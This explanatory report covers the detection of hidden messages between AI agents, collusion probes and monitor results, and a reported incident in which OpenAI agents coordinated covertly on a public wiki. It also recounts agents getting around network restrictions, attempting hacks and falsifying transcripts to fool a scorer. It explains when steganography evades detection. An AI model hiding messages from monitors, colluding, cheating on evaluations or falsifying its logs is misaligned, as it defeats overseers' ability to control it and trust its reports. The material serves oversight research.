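D = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

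The sum runs over all possible texts. D, measured in nats, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates Cachin's definition, under which a method of hiding messages is ε-secure if D is less than ε and perfectly secure if D is zero.

Under perfect security, texts with hidden messages have the same distribution as ordinary texts, so no test of the text alone can detect them better than chance. Any such test amounts to a set of texts that the warden will flag. The true-positive rate is the probability that a text with a hidden message falls in that set, and the false-positive rate is the probability that an ordinary text does. Identical distributions make these rates equal, so a warden who flags 1 percent of ordinary texts will also flag 1 percent of texts with hidden messages.

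When D is small but not zero, Pinsker's inequality limits what the warden can achieve:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ √(D/2)

Suppose that 50 percent of ordinary emails open with a greeting, that 51 percent of emails with hidden messages do, and that they differ in no other way. D is then about 0.0002 nats, so the warden's advantage can't exceed √0.0001, or 0.01. The best test is to flag every email with a greeting. It catches 51 percent of the hidden messages and wrongly flags 50 percent of the ordinary emails, so its advantage is 0.01.

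The warden does better with many emails from one sender. If the emails are independent, their divergences add up, so 2,500 of them have a D of 0.5 and the upper limit on the warden's advantage rises to √0.25, or 0.5. An innocent sender would use about 1,250 greetings and a guilty one about 1,275, but chance typically moves such a count by about 25, so the best achievable advantage is lower than the limit, at about 0.38. A warden who falsely flags about 1 percent of innocent senders would catch only about 9 percent of guilty ones.

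*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a method that achieves perfect security for certain simple sources of text, and proves that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable. Nobody knows the exact distribution of human writing, but someone who runs a language model knows the distribution of its ordinary output because the model calculates a probability for every possible next word.

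Hiding messages in generated text still has practical problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) reports that most methods that generate text with a language model require the sender and the receiver to have the same open model. Models hosted by a vendor can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, which often prevents the receiver from recovering the message. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that found statistical traces in programs even though their underlying method was secure in theory.

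### Looking for the effects of a hidden message

To apply Cachin's test, an overseer needs to know what ordinary text looks like. This is hard to establish for a model's chain of thought, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which ones are innocent, and normal reasoning varies a lot between models. Overseers therefore tend to look for text that seems strange, but this approach can flag harmless by-products of training and miss hidden messages that look normal.

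In February 2026, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues proposed looking at what a text allows its readers to do (*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*). They reason that agents hide information for a purpose, so the information should eventually affect what the receiver does. A text with a hidden message should then help a reader who can decode it more than one who can't.

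The method compares two readers. The receiver is the agent suspected of knowing the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. The overseer gives both of them a task with known answers and scores them with and without the suspicious text. Each reader's gain is its best achievable score with the text minus its best score without it. The steganographic gap is

Δ = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

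Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, the share of the text's benefit that only the receiver gets. Suppose both readers answer 40 percent of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 90 percent correctly and the sentinel 50 percent. Their gains are 50 and 10 points, so Δ is 40 points and the normalised gap is 40/50, or 0.8.

An overseer can use this measure only under three conditions. First, the overseer must be able to intercept the text and show it to both readers. Second, the overseer must be able to score their responses somewhere safe, before anything irreversible happens. Third, the hidden content must affect the receiver's behaviour during the test, because an agent that stores an instruction for next month will show no gap today. An operator can often meet the first two conditions for its own agents, but a company that only receives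 messages from another company's agent usually can't, since it has no copy of the receiver to test.

#### Tests with content hidden on purpose

Anwar and colleagues considered the steganographic abilities of current models rudimentary, so they created the hidden content themselves. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, exam questions and a puzzle about coin flips. The receiver got this reasoning intact, while the sentinel got a version with some words in code. When the sentinel was a copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the share of coded words increased. With a smaller model as the sentinel, the gap started below zero, because readable reasoning helped the smaller model more.

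In the second experiment, the researchers trained models to use code words while solving the coin puzzle. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the receiver used four code words and the sentinel knew none. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel had learned two of the four, and was close to zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model.

In the third, more realistic experiment, the team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to encode its reasoning while it planted a backdoor in a program, and the readers had to find the input that triggered the backdoor. The gap grew with the number of training examples the writer had received. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 understood more of the encoded reasoning than sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they were more like the writer.

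These experiments show that the measure responds to hidden content when the researchers know it is there. It is less clear how often an overseer would find hidden content without knowing what to look for, because the result depends on the task. In one test, the researchers encoded the words of a solution but left its numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to predict the answer, since the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to spot remarks the researchers had inserted about being tested.

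A gap can also appear without a code, because a sentinel that is less capable than the receiver, or that the overseer has prompted badly, will benefit less even from open text. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a code. The test could also miss a real code if the receiver recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

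Sometimes there is no gap even though the text carries information it shouldn't. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then predicted the decision from its own summary. In the invented data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. When the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality, it learned to describe English applicants in a negative tone. Its predictions were about 90 percent accurate. Judging only by whether income exceeded expenses, the legitimate rule, would have been right only 70 percent of the time.

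The sentinel predicted the decisions from the summaries as well as the receiver did, so the gap was not positive. That result is correct under the definition, because any capable reader can pick up the tone. But an overseer who relied on the gap alone would have approved summaries that let an applicant's nationality decide the loan.

Overseers can also use the measure to make hidden content readable. Giving the sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap in the coin puzzle and helped the sentinel work out the code words more often. The researchers also nearly eliminated the gap by training a small model to paraphrase coded reasoning into a form the sentinel could use, while keeping the receiver's answers the same.

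Anthropic uses a different test to check whether a model has learned to use coded reasoning. It has another model paraphrase the reasoning. It then trains two copies of an earlier version of the model, one on the originals and one on the paraphrases, and compares their performance. If the copy trained on the originals does better, the originals may have contained something that the paraphrasing removed. Anwar and colleagues point out that paraphrasing can also remove legitimate steps, causing a false alarm, or leave a code intact, so that the test misses it. As of April 2026, they knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly reported testing for coded reasoning.

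### Agents from different companies

Suppliers' agents bidding for the same contracts could secretly agree on who wins each round and at what price. Each bid might look reasonable, and the auction platform can't inspect the suppliers' models or prompts. Ghanem designed a detector for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (August 2026). It uses only the agents' messages, their tool calls and the time of each, all of which such a platform could record.

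The main signal is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Mutual information measures the divergence between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated, and it is zero if they are unrelated. If the wording of one supplier's bid predicts, over hundreds of auctions, whether a different supplier wins, the wording may be a signal. The auction platform can find this pattern without decoding the signal, but it needs many auctions because a single one can't reveal a correlation.

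The second signal comes from a permutation test. The software calculates a statistic that links each agent to the outcomes, then shuffles the agents' names many times and recalculates it after each shuffle. If the agents are interchangeable, the real value should look like the shuffled ones. A value several standard deviations away suggests that particular agents are unusually linked to the outcomes. The other three signals are unusual word frequencies and patterns in message timing and in the tools that agents call.

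Honest markets can produce some of the same signals. A low bid predicts who will win, and a supplier with a cheaper factory wins more often than its rivals, so honest agents aren't interchangeable. The detector therefore depends heavily on calibration. A classifier combines the five signals into one score, and Ghanem sets the alarm at a level that only 1 percent of known honest auctions would exceed, or 0.1 percent for a stricter setting. The stricter setting needs about a thousand honest auctions, and they have to resemble the market the platform wants to monitor.

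Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works. The paper includes tables of detection rates at both settings but labels every number in them as a placeholder for future experiments.

#### Too slow to detect

The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. Agents that send more hidden information per round generally have to depart further from ordinary behaviour, which increases D. If they send little enough, they can keep D so low that, by Pinsker's inequality, no detector with the same records can do meaningfully better than chance. Keeping D at or below 0.005 nats, for example, limits a detector's advantage to five percentage points. If a platform records only a quarter of the messages, its share of D is at most about a quarter, which halves the limit on its advantage.

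Ghanem expects the threshold where detection fails to be roughly one bit per round for agents without tools. One bit is enough to choose between two options, and two bits are enough to pick a winner from four suppliers. The scenarios in the planned experiments need only one to three bits per round, so agents might be able to rig an auction at or near that threshold.

The one-bit estimate is a guess about how skilfully real agents would hide their messages. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* proves that, for the sources it covers, a perfectly hidden message can use nearly all the randomness in the text. An ideal sender could therefore hide far more than one bit in a long, varied text.

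Ghanem's argument implies that access to tools would raise the threshold rate below which detection fails, because tools give agents more places to hide information and so let them send more without being noticed. However, Ghanem writes that tools would lower this threshold.

### What monitors caught in simulated groups

Researchers have measured detection rates for an easier case, in which one overseer can look inside all the agents. As a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them.

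In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which some members had secret orders to work together. They tested the probes on blackjack games in which colluding players passed information about the cards through public signals. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had examples of the signalling. Even with examples from the committees, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

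On each of four open models, the best method of combining the probes' scores reached an AUROC of 99 to 100 percent. But no single method was best across all models and tasks, so an overseer would not have known in advance which to use.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a more basic problem with such scores. In the earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an order to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the order, whether or not the agent followed it.

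Mohsin and Rahman tested committees of three to eight agents, all running on the open model Qwen3-14B, that debated for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 of the runs, some members had orders to secretly steer the committee toward the option that the evidence didn't support. When two or more members had these orders, they also had a private channel that the monitor couldn't read. They succeeded in 412 of the 1,000 runs. Mohsin and Rahman also added agents that received the same order and refused, to separate receiving the order from deciding to follow it.

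The table shows how many of the 1,000 attempts each monitor caught before the vote. Each monitor's alarm was set to go off in 1 percent of the runs without collusion, which included groups with members who had refused.

| Monitor | What it examined | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on each member's stated position | Public debate | 5% |
| Two language models as judges | Public debate | 10% and 25% |
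| Two classifiers trained on the agents' wording | Public debate | 18% and 20% |
| Probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method | Activations | 6% |
| Probe also trained on refusals and other innocent groups | Activations | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices and on innocent groups | Activations | 45% |

The monitors that read the debate did poorly mainly because the debate contained little evidence of collusion. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluding member argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Most of those attempts failed, but an operator would presumably still want to know about them.

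The 86 percent overstates how well the probe detects collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the order to collude and the private messages from the model's input text, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers dropped from 100 to 61 percent. The probe also flagged 59 percent of groups whose members had received the order but not acted on it. In live monitoring, it usually raised the alarm in the same round that the order arrived.

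An operator that can read its agents' prompts would find such an order without a probe. The probe could still be useful if an attacker slipped the order into an agent's input, or if an agent picked up the goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second possibility by training a collusive goal into some agents, with no order in any prompt. At its original alarm setting, the probe flagged all of these agents' groups, but also 21 to 28 percent of honest groups.

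Mohsin and Rahman designed the probe in the last row of the table to recognise the decision to collude rather than the order to do so. They first trained it only on agents that had all received the same order and were free to refuse, so it couldn't use the order to tell those that joined from those that refused. This version caught 19 percent of attempts. Adding innocent groups that had never received the order to the training data raised the figure to 45 percent, but the probe may then have relied partly on the order again. More examples of agents that joined brought no clear improvement. When the goal came from training instead of a prompt, a probe of this kind raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the groups. Overseers don't yet have a reliable way to tell which agents chose to collude and not just which were asked to.

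One method combined the agents' scores to identify exactly which agents were involved, without needing their number in advance. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the result mostly reflects which agents had received the order. It would help an investigator trace where the order went, but it is weaker evidence of what each agent decided to do.

Both teams also tested their probes on collusion that nobody had ordered. In one set of recordings, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 89 percent. The agents in those recordings had discussed their plans openly, much like the OpenAI agents that coordinated on a public wiki. In Rose and colleagues' setting, only 2 of 229 colluding runs mentioned the coordination in the transcript, and their probes transferred only partially to that setting. An overseer therefore needs both to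 read what agents write and to inspect their activations, and neither method is dependable when agents collude silently and without orders.

Probes also require access to every agent's activations. A company that rents its models from a vendor doesn't have that access, and neither does the operator of a marketplace full of other companies' agents.

### What models can hide when told to

In the committee experiments, the agents coordinated through a private channel, so they didn't have to hide anything in their public messages. In October 2026, Tailor and colleagues tested whether models can hide messages in ordinary answers. They gave each model an everyday question, a secret phrase of one to four words, and a rule for hiding the phrase in the answer. A second copy of the model received the answer and the rule and tried to recover the phrase.

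The team tested three models on 2,400 texts each. The second copy recovered the phrase from 53 percent of texts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, 59 percent by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 89 percent by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The phrase was plainly visible in only 14 of these texts. Success also depended on the rule, and Claude Haiku recovered 86 percent of phrases with its best rule and 5 percent with its worst.

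These models didn't always read the hidden text accurately. The researchers edited some of Gemini's texts so that the hidden phrase differed by one letter. Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, and returned the altered one in only 4. It may have corrected what looked like a spelling mistake, since many of the edits produced nonsense words. A receiver that does this can recover familiar phrases despite errors, but might garble a password or an account number.

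#### Who can find the message

Tailor and colleagues also wrote software to search each text for its secret phrase. They gave the software the phrase and a list of ways a model might have hidden it. The software still found no trace of the phrase in 946 of the 4,821 texts (about a fifth) from which a model had recovered it. In 706 other cases, it found the phrase only after the researchers had studied the texts and added patterns that their rules had not specified. Gemini wrote nearly all of those texts. An overseer who checks for known codes without knowing the message would presumably miss more.

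Models from other vendors often couldn't read Gemini's texts either. The researchers gave all three models the same 158 texts with one type of hidden pattern, 153 of them written by Gemini. Gemini recovered the hidden phrase from 157 texts, GPT-5.4-mini from 19 and Claude Haiku from one. This makes secret communication between different vendors' agents harder, but it also means an overseer's model may miss a message that a copy of the writer would understand. Anwar and colleagues' experience with GPT-4.1 suggests the same. An overseer looking for hidden messages should probably include a copy of the suspected model among its sentinels.

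The researchers also asked models to rate how suspicious an answer looked, without telling them the phrase or the rule. The ratings separated two groups of Gemini's texts with different hidden patterns from ordinary answers with AUROCs of 98 and 72 percent. In a larger test with six models and eight rules, 8 of the 48 combinations scored below 50 percent, so the monitor tended to find the ordinary answers more suspicious. One of the eight was close enough to 50 percent to be chance. The ordinary answers in this test responded to different questions, which may explain part of the result, but a low suspicion score is still poor evidence that a text has no hidden pattern.

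#### From a short phrase to a hidden plan

A four-word phrase is long enough to name a bidder or a price, so even this limited ability could matter in an auction. Reasoning in hidden text is harder. Anwar and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which models told to reason in encoded text managed it with simple codes but did worse with more complex ones. If that still holds, agents can hide a signal more easily than the planning behind it, so an overseer who reads the chain of thought may find the plan there. Duzan and Stickland found limits to such monitoring, however.

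All the models in Tailor and colleagues' main test were explicitly told to hide something. Rose and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simple hidden signals emerged during training without such instructions, because the training rewarded the wrong behaviour. That experiment shows that hidden signals can emerge this way, but not how often they do in models people use.

The three models are also smaller and cheaper than their vendors' flagships. The study didn't test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it doesn't show how much more the strongest models of late 2026 could hide, or whether a monitor would detect it.

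## OpenAI agents that coordinated on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, agents run by OpenAI coordinated for weeks by posting messages in terse but readable English on public websites. Most of the messages were on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues counted about 18,000 posts and released most of them for others to check. They published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September 2026, two months after the last post.

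### A timed quiz with repeated questions

The agents were looking up public statistics, such as wages in US census data or education figures from the OECD. The questions came in series, usually of five. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes when it could search the web but did not know what OpenAI would ask next. After that it had about a minute per question. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that some later time limits were as short as 13 seconds. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI was training its models or testing them.

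OpenAI intended the agents to read the internet but not to write on it. Its restrictions relied on the convention that websites use different types of request for reading and changing pages. DseWiki runs on software more than 20 years old that does not follow this convention (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*), so the agents could post there while formally obeying the restrictions.

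The agents had good reason to post because later groups got the same questions as earlier ones. On 16 June, one agent wrote that the answer for Nevada was 20,369. About twenty minutes later, another reported that it had got the same question with 30 seconds left and "answered 20,369 instantly". Agents also exchanged ways around OpenAI's network restrictions. On 20 June, one posted a technique, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully.

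Published counts of the posts differ mostly because they cover different things. The researchers' figure of 18,000 covers six wikis from 11 May to 2 July. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone. The public dataset has 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki. Some short posts are permanently lost because the wiki does not keep old edits below a certain length. Cornelißen counted about 4,584 pages created by the agents, compared with the 2,640 that DseWiki had accumulated since 2001.

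It isn't clear how so many separate agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests they may have learned of it in training, if earlier agents did well by using it and the training reinforced the habit, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first post on DseWiki |
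| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts removing them |
| 16 June | Agents begin to message one another directly, and make about 13,000 edits within a week |
| 21 June | Internet addresses related to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The edits stop abruptly |
| 26 June | 33 OpenAI-related addresses visit |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits, on a different topic |
| Late August | Two outside researchers find the posts |
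| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish, and OpenAI confirms the incident soon afterwards |

The moderator, the first person known to have noticed anything, deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks. On the busiest days, the moderator removed about 100 pages while about 400 new ones appeared. The agents replaced the wiki's home page with a list of links nine times, and somebody restored it each time. On 19 June, an agent worked out that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would last longer.

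This must have looked like spam to the moderator, since the earliest posts were lists of links. Some of the agents' names mentioned OpenAI, but someone deleting hundreds of pages has little reason to investigate the names on them. The moderator had detected unwanted edits, but had not detected that AI agents were coordinating.

OpenAI's discovery of the wiki is visible only because DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses. The visits of 21 and 26 June suggest that people at the company knew about the wiki by late June. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet. Late June was ten weeks before the article, so the staff who visited may not have told those officials at once, or the sources may have been imprecise. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan,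 2026) reports that OpenAI's public statement did not mention when the company found out.

Stan (2026) writes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no automated monitoring caught the activity, but an automated alert may have been what led OpenAI's staff to the almost abandoned wiki on 21 June. If so, the alert came four weeks after the first post on DseWiki and five days after the agents had begun to cheat together on a large scale.

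The outside researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. They had started searching the web for stray agents after the attack on Hugging Face, with no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website an agent that was only supposed to read might be able to write on. Its answers included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it named the software family that DseWiki belongs to.

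After the story became public, other people quickly found more activity by the agents. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *OpenAIs Agenten* on 10 September that researchers had traced the same agents to more than 20 other websites, including the link shorteners of several universities. Reuters reviewed findings from six researchers and groups and described the behaviour as in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that its own search had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI ran, nearly all of them tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). The foundation also found failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

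On 4 September, Helmut Leitner, who runs DseWiki from Graz, Austria, began requiring a password for editing. The wiki had been open to everyone for 25 years.

### Plain text that nobody read in time

The agents on DseWiki labelled their answers as answers, signed their posts and described what they were doing. Anyone who opened the edit history and knew a little about AI could have understood roughly what was going on, without a statistical test, a decoder or access to the agents' activations. The messages in the previous section, by contrast, were hidden by design, so an overseer could read every word and still miss them.

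However, hardly anyone visited DseWiki, and the one person who dealt with the posts was trying to remove them. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to look at the wiki, since it believed its agents could not write on the internet.

OpenAI probably had a better record than the wiki did. Willison infers from the agents' posts that their web traffic passed through a proxy, an intermediary server that OpenAI controlled. If OpenAI kept the proxy's logs, they contained the edits. But edits to DseWiki used the kind of request that normally only reads a page, so a monitor that counted write requests would have missed them. Someone had to check what the requests contained or where they went. Thousands of visits to a dormant German wiki during a task about American wages would have been fairly conspicuous to anyone who checked.

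The Wikimedia case is similar. The foundation has professional staff and its own server records, but it investigated only after others had shown what to look for. Such retrospective searches seem to work well, but they work only if someone kept the records, and they come too late to stop the agents.

### What tied the posts to OpenAI

Before OpenAI confirmed the incident, the evidence linking it to the company was circumstantial. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) summarises the main evidence, and medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) adds that the speed of the posts helped the researchers recognise that agents had written them. Speed doesn't help identify which company's agents were responsible, because any company's agents are fast.

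| Evidence | What it supports | Why it would not be enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and described themselves as OpenAI's | The agents took OpenAI to be their operator | Anyone can type a name, and agents can be wrong about who runs them |
| 98.5% of agent edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure addresses | The software ran in a data centre, not in many people's homes | Azure rents computers to a huge number of customers |
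| OpenAI-related addresses visited, and the edits stopped a day later | OpenAI knew, and could probably stop the agents | Staff might have been investigating someone else's agents |
| OpenAI confirmed the incident | OpenAI was the operator | It does not link each post to a particular run or agent |

The names are the weakest evidence. An impostor could have chosen them to embarrass OpenAI, and the agents on this wiki also impersonated its moderators. The names are more persuasive when combined with the content, because a hoaxer would have had to invent thousands of consistent messages about timed questions on a site where almost nobody would see them.

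The Azure addresses narrow the search only slightly, because many companies besides OpenAI use Microsoft's data centres. The agents also sometimes used other cloud providers and an anonymity network, so the Azure addresses would not have covered all of their activity even if only OpenAI used Azure.

The timing of the visits makes them the strongest circumstantial evidence. The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days and stopped the day after the first visit. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably intervened. The agents' brief return on 1 and 2 July complicates this a little, but OpenAI could have stopped one run and missed another.

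Even together, these three items don't show clearly whether OpenAI ran the agents or only supplied the models. If a customer had used OpenAI's models to run agents on Azure, the agents might still have called themselves OpenAI's, and OpenAI could have visited the wiki and then suspended the customer's account. The tasks make this less likely, since timed questions repeated for group after group look like a model developer's training or testing, but other organisations test models too. Planting content for OpenAI to look for in its logs might have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but only if the company cooperated.

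OpenAI's confirmation was therefore stronger evidence than everything else combined. The company at first declined to comment on the substance of the study because it had not seen it before publication. It then acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and described it as misalignment, meaning that the AI had failed to follow human intentions. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised a disclosure framework. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for events like this one. The European Commission told reporters that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

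OpenAI had passed up earlier opportunities to disclose the wiki incident. Its August report on the Hugging Face attack didn't mention the wiki, which the company said was because the two were unrelated. Nolan reports that after that attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI's reply of 31 August left out the wiki, and calls the omission a cover-up. Reuters' sources described internal resistance to a wider investigation, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

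### Earlier traces on a URL scanner

The agents also left public records outside DseWiki. The website urlquery.net opens a web address on a user's behalf, checks it for threats and can publish a report. An agent that isn't allowed to reach a page directly can ask such a service to fetch it. On 23 September, the AI research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which released about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

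The scans carried no agent names, so Cable and colleagues connected them to the wiki by comparing which data sources the agents sought, how they tried to reach them, and when. The links are much stronger for some scans than for others.

| Activity | When | Link to the wiki agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hacking attempts on Data USA, a statistics site | 28 May | Direct, through shared targets, tactics and timing |
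| Failed hacking attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Direct, for the same reasons |
| Failed hacking attempts on the University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Less certain, though the wiki agents had also used this site |
| Thousands of scans that share an unusual technique | From mid-April | Many of the same data sources, and a collapse on the same day as the wiki posts |
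| A search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics | 6 March | The same technique as the later scans |
| Searches for theme-park and Thai government statistics | November 2025 | Some of the same sources, but simpler methods |

A shared target is weak evidence by itself, because many people and programs use public statistics sites. A shared unusual technique is better evidence, although agents running on similar models might well invent the same one independently. The common end date is hard to explain by coincidence, because separate operators have no reason to stop on the same day, while a single operator that shuts down a run stops its agents everywhere at once. The telecom company that noticed simultaneous browser updates used similar reasoning.

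The end date is useful evidence only for activity that continued until June. For the scan of 6 March, Cable and colleagues rely on the technique and on the agent's behaviour, since it began with a plain request and tried more elaborate ones as each attempt failed. They are fairly confident that it was an agent. If they are right, this behaviour began about two months before the earliest incident previously reported. They are less sure about the November 2025 searches, which were simple enough that another agent or an ordinary script might have made them. Similar scans continued until at least 16 September 2026, so what OpenAI stopped in June may have been only part of the activity.

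The progression from simple lookups in November to hacking attempts in May is consistent with models learning these habits over several training runs, though Cable and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove this. The tasks in these cases were unrelated to security, and the agents turned to hacking when ordinary ways of getting a number had failed.

On the day the study appeared, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI had breached a government site in June (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). OpenAI acknowledged involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably overlaps with what they found, which would support their attribution. But the public scans showed only failed attempts, while Bot Mutiny refers to access to a Medicare portal. Either the government was describing a different action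 by the agents, or the successful steps left no public scan. Cable and colleagues had warned that they could not see private scans or other routes.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) added data from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in much the same way. The new data showed two more failed hacking attempts, against a US Department of Education database and Canada's national library and archives. Agents had also probed many other US government sites less aggressively, but the data showed no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

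### The message board inside OpenAI

Von Arx and colleagues believe that a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Those agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside OpenAI and exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied their software packages. Many of the messages began with "zz", which resembles the "ZZZ" of the wiki backups, and Mowshowitz sees this as a possible connection. But the two groups could easily have come up with it independently, because names that start with z sort last in an alphabetical list.

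OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. This board was about four times as busy as all six wikis together, and all of its activity took place on OpenAI's own equipment. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

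OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem before July. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that an internal team observed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert flagged unusual network activity. The responders traced it to evaluations and decided the run could continue. In early July, the load from the agents brought down the package server, and OpenAI rebuilt it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

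Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Disclosure would have brought outside scrutiny, and another company might have recognised the pattern. But OpenAI already had several warnings about agents communicating when they shouldn't, including one from the server the agents later used. Those warnings did not prevent the attack, and one more might not have either.

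OpenAI's technical report explains that the company had disabled some of its normal safeguards for these evaluations so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. OpenAI also maintains that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as one part of understanding what went wrong. The company plans to extend its monitoring of chains of thought and improve its alerts. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar choice about safeguards that same month in its test of Mythos 5.

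The claim about the product guardrails is plausible for an attack on another company's servers, which is the kind of action they are meant to catch. It applies less clearly to the wiki, because an agent that looks up a wage figure and copies it to a web page does nothing dangerous in any single step. A monitor built to recognise harm might have let thousands of those posts through.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

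OpenAI still had the transcripts of what each agent did, which investigators would normally treat as the most reliable record. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 of them. In roughly 7 percent of those they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the transcript, so that it showed one command while the computer ran another.

The agents were trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and had found a way to produce the right answer without solving them. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tampered with the evidence, but OpenAI had apparently never implemented that check. In every case where Wijk and colleagues saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, it was trying to deceive the scorer and not a human.

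All the observed falsifications were small, and by 13 July the agents had not found a way to change entries already in the log. The agents also showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, where they were often explicit about what they planned to fake. An investigator could look for mismatches between this reasoning and the recorded commands.

The 7 percent figure can't be applied to agents in general. Wijk and colleagues looked only at agents that had used the message board, and many of them were working together on ways to falsify transcripts. The figure could also be too low for this group, because it counts only the alterations the investigators found. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

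Still, the finding weakens most proposals for tracing agents, because they assume that an honest operator's log is accurate. OpenAI could have handed over every transcript in good faith, and some would still have been wrong about which commands ran. DseWiki's edit history was less prone to this problem. The agents could add false entries or use false names, but the wiki's server recorded the time and network address of each edit, and most of the text stayed in the history after the moderator deleted the agents' pages.

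## Tracing an agent to the account that runs it

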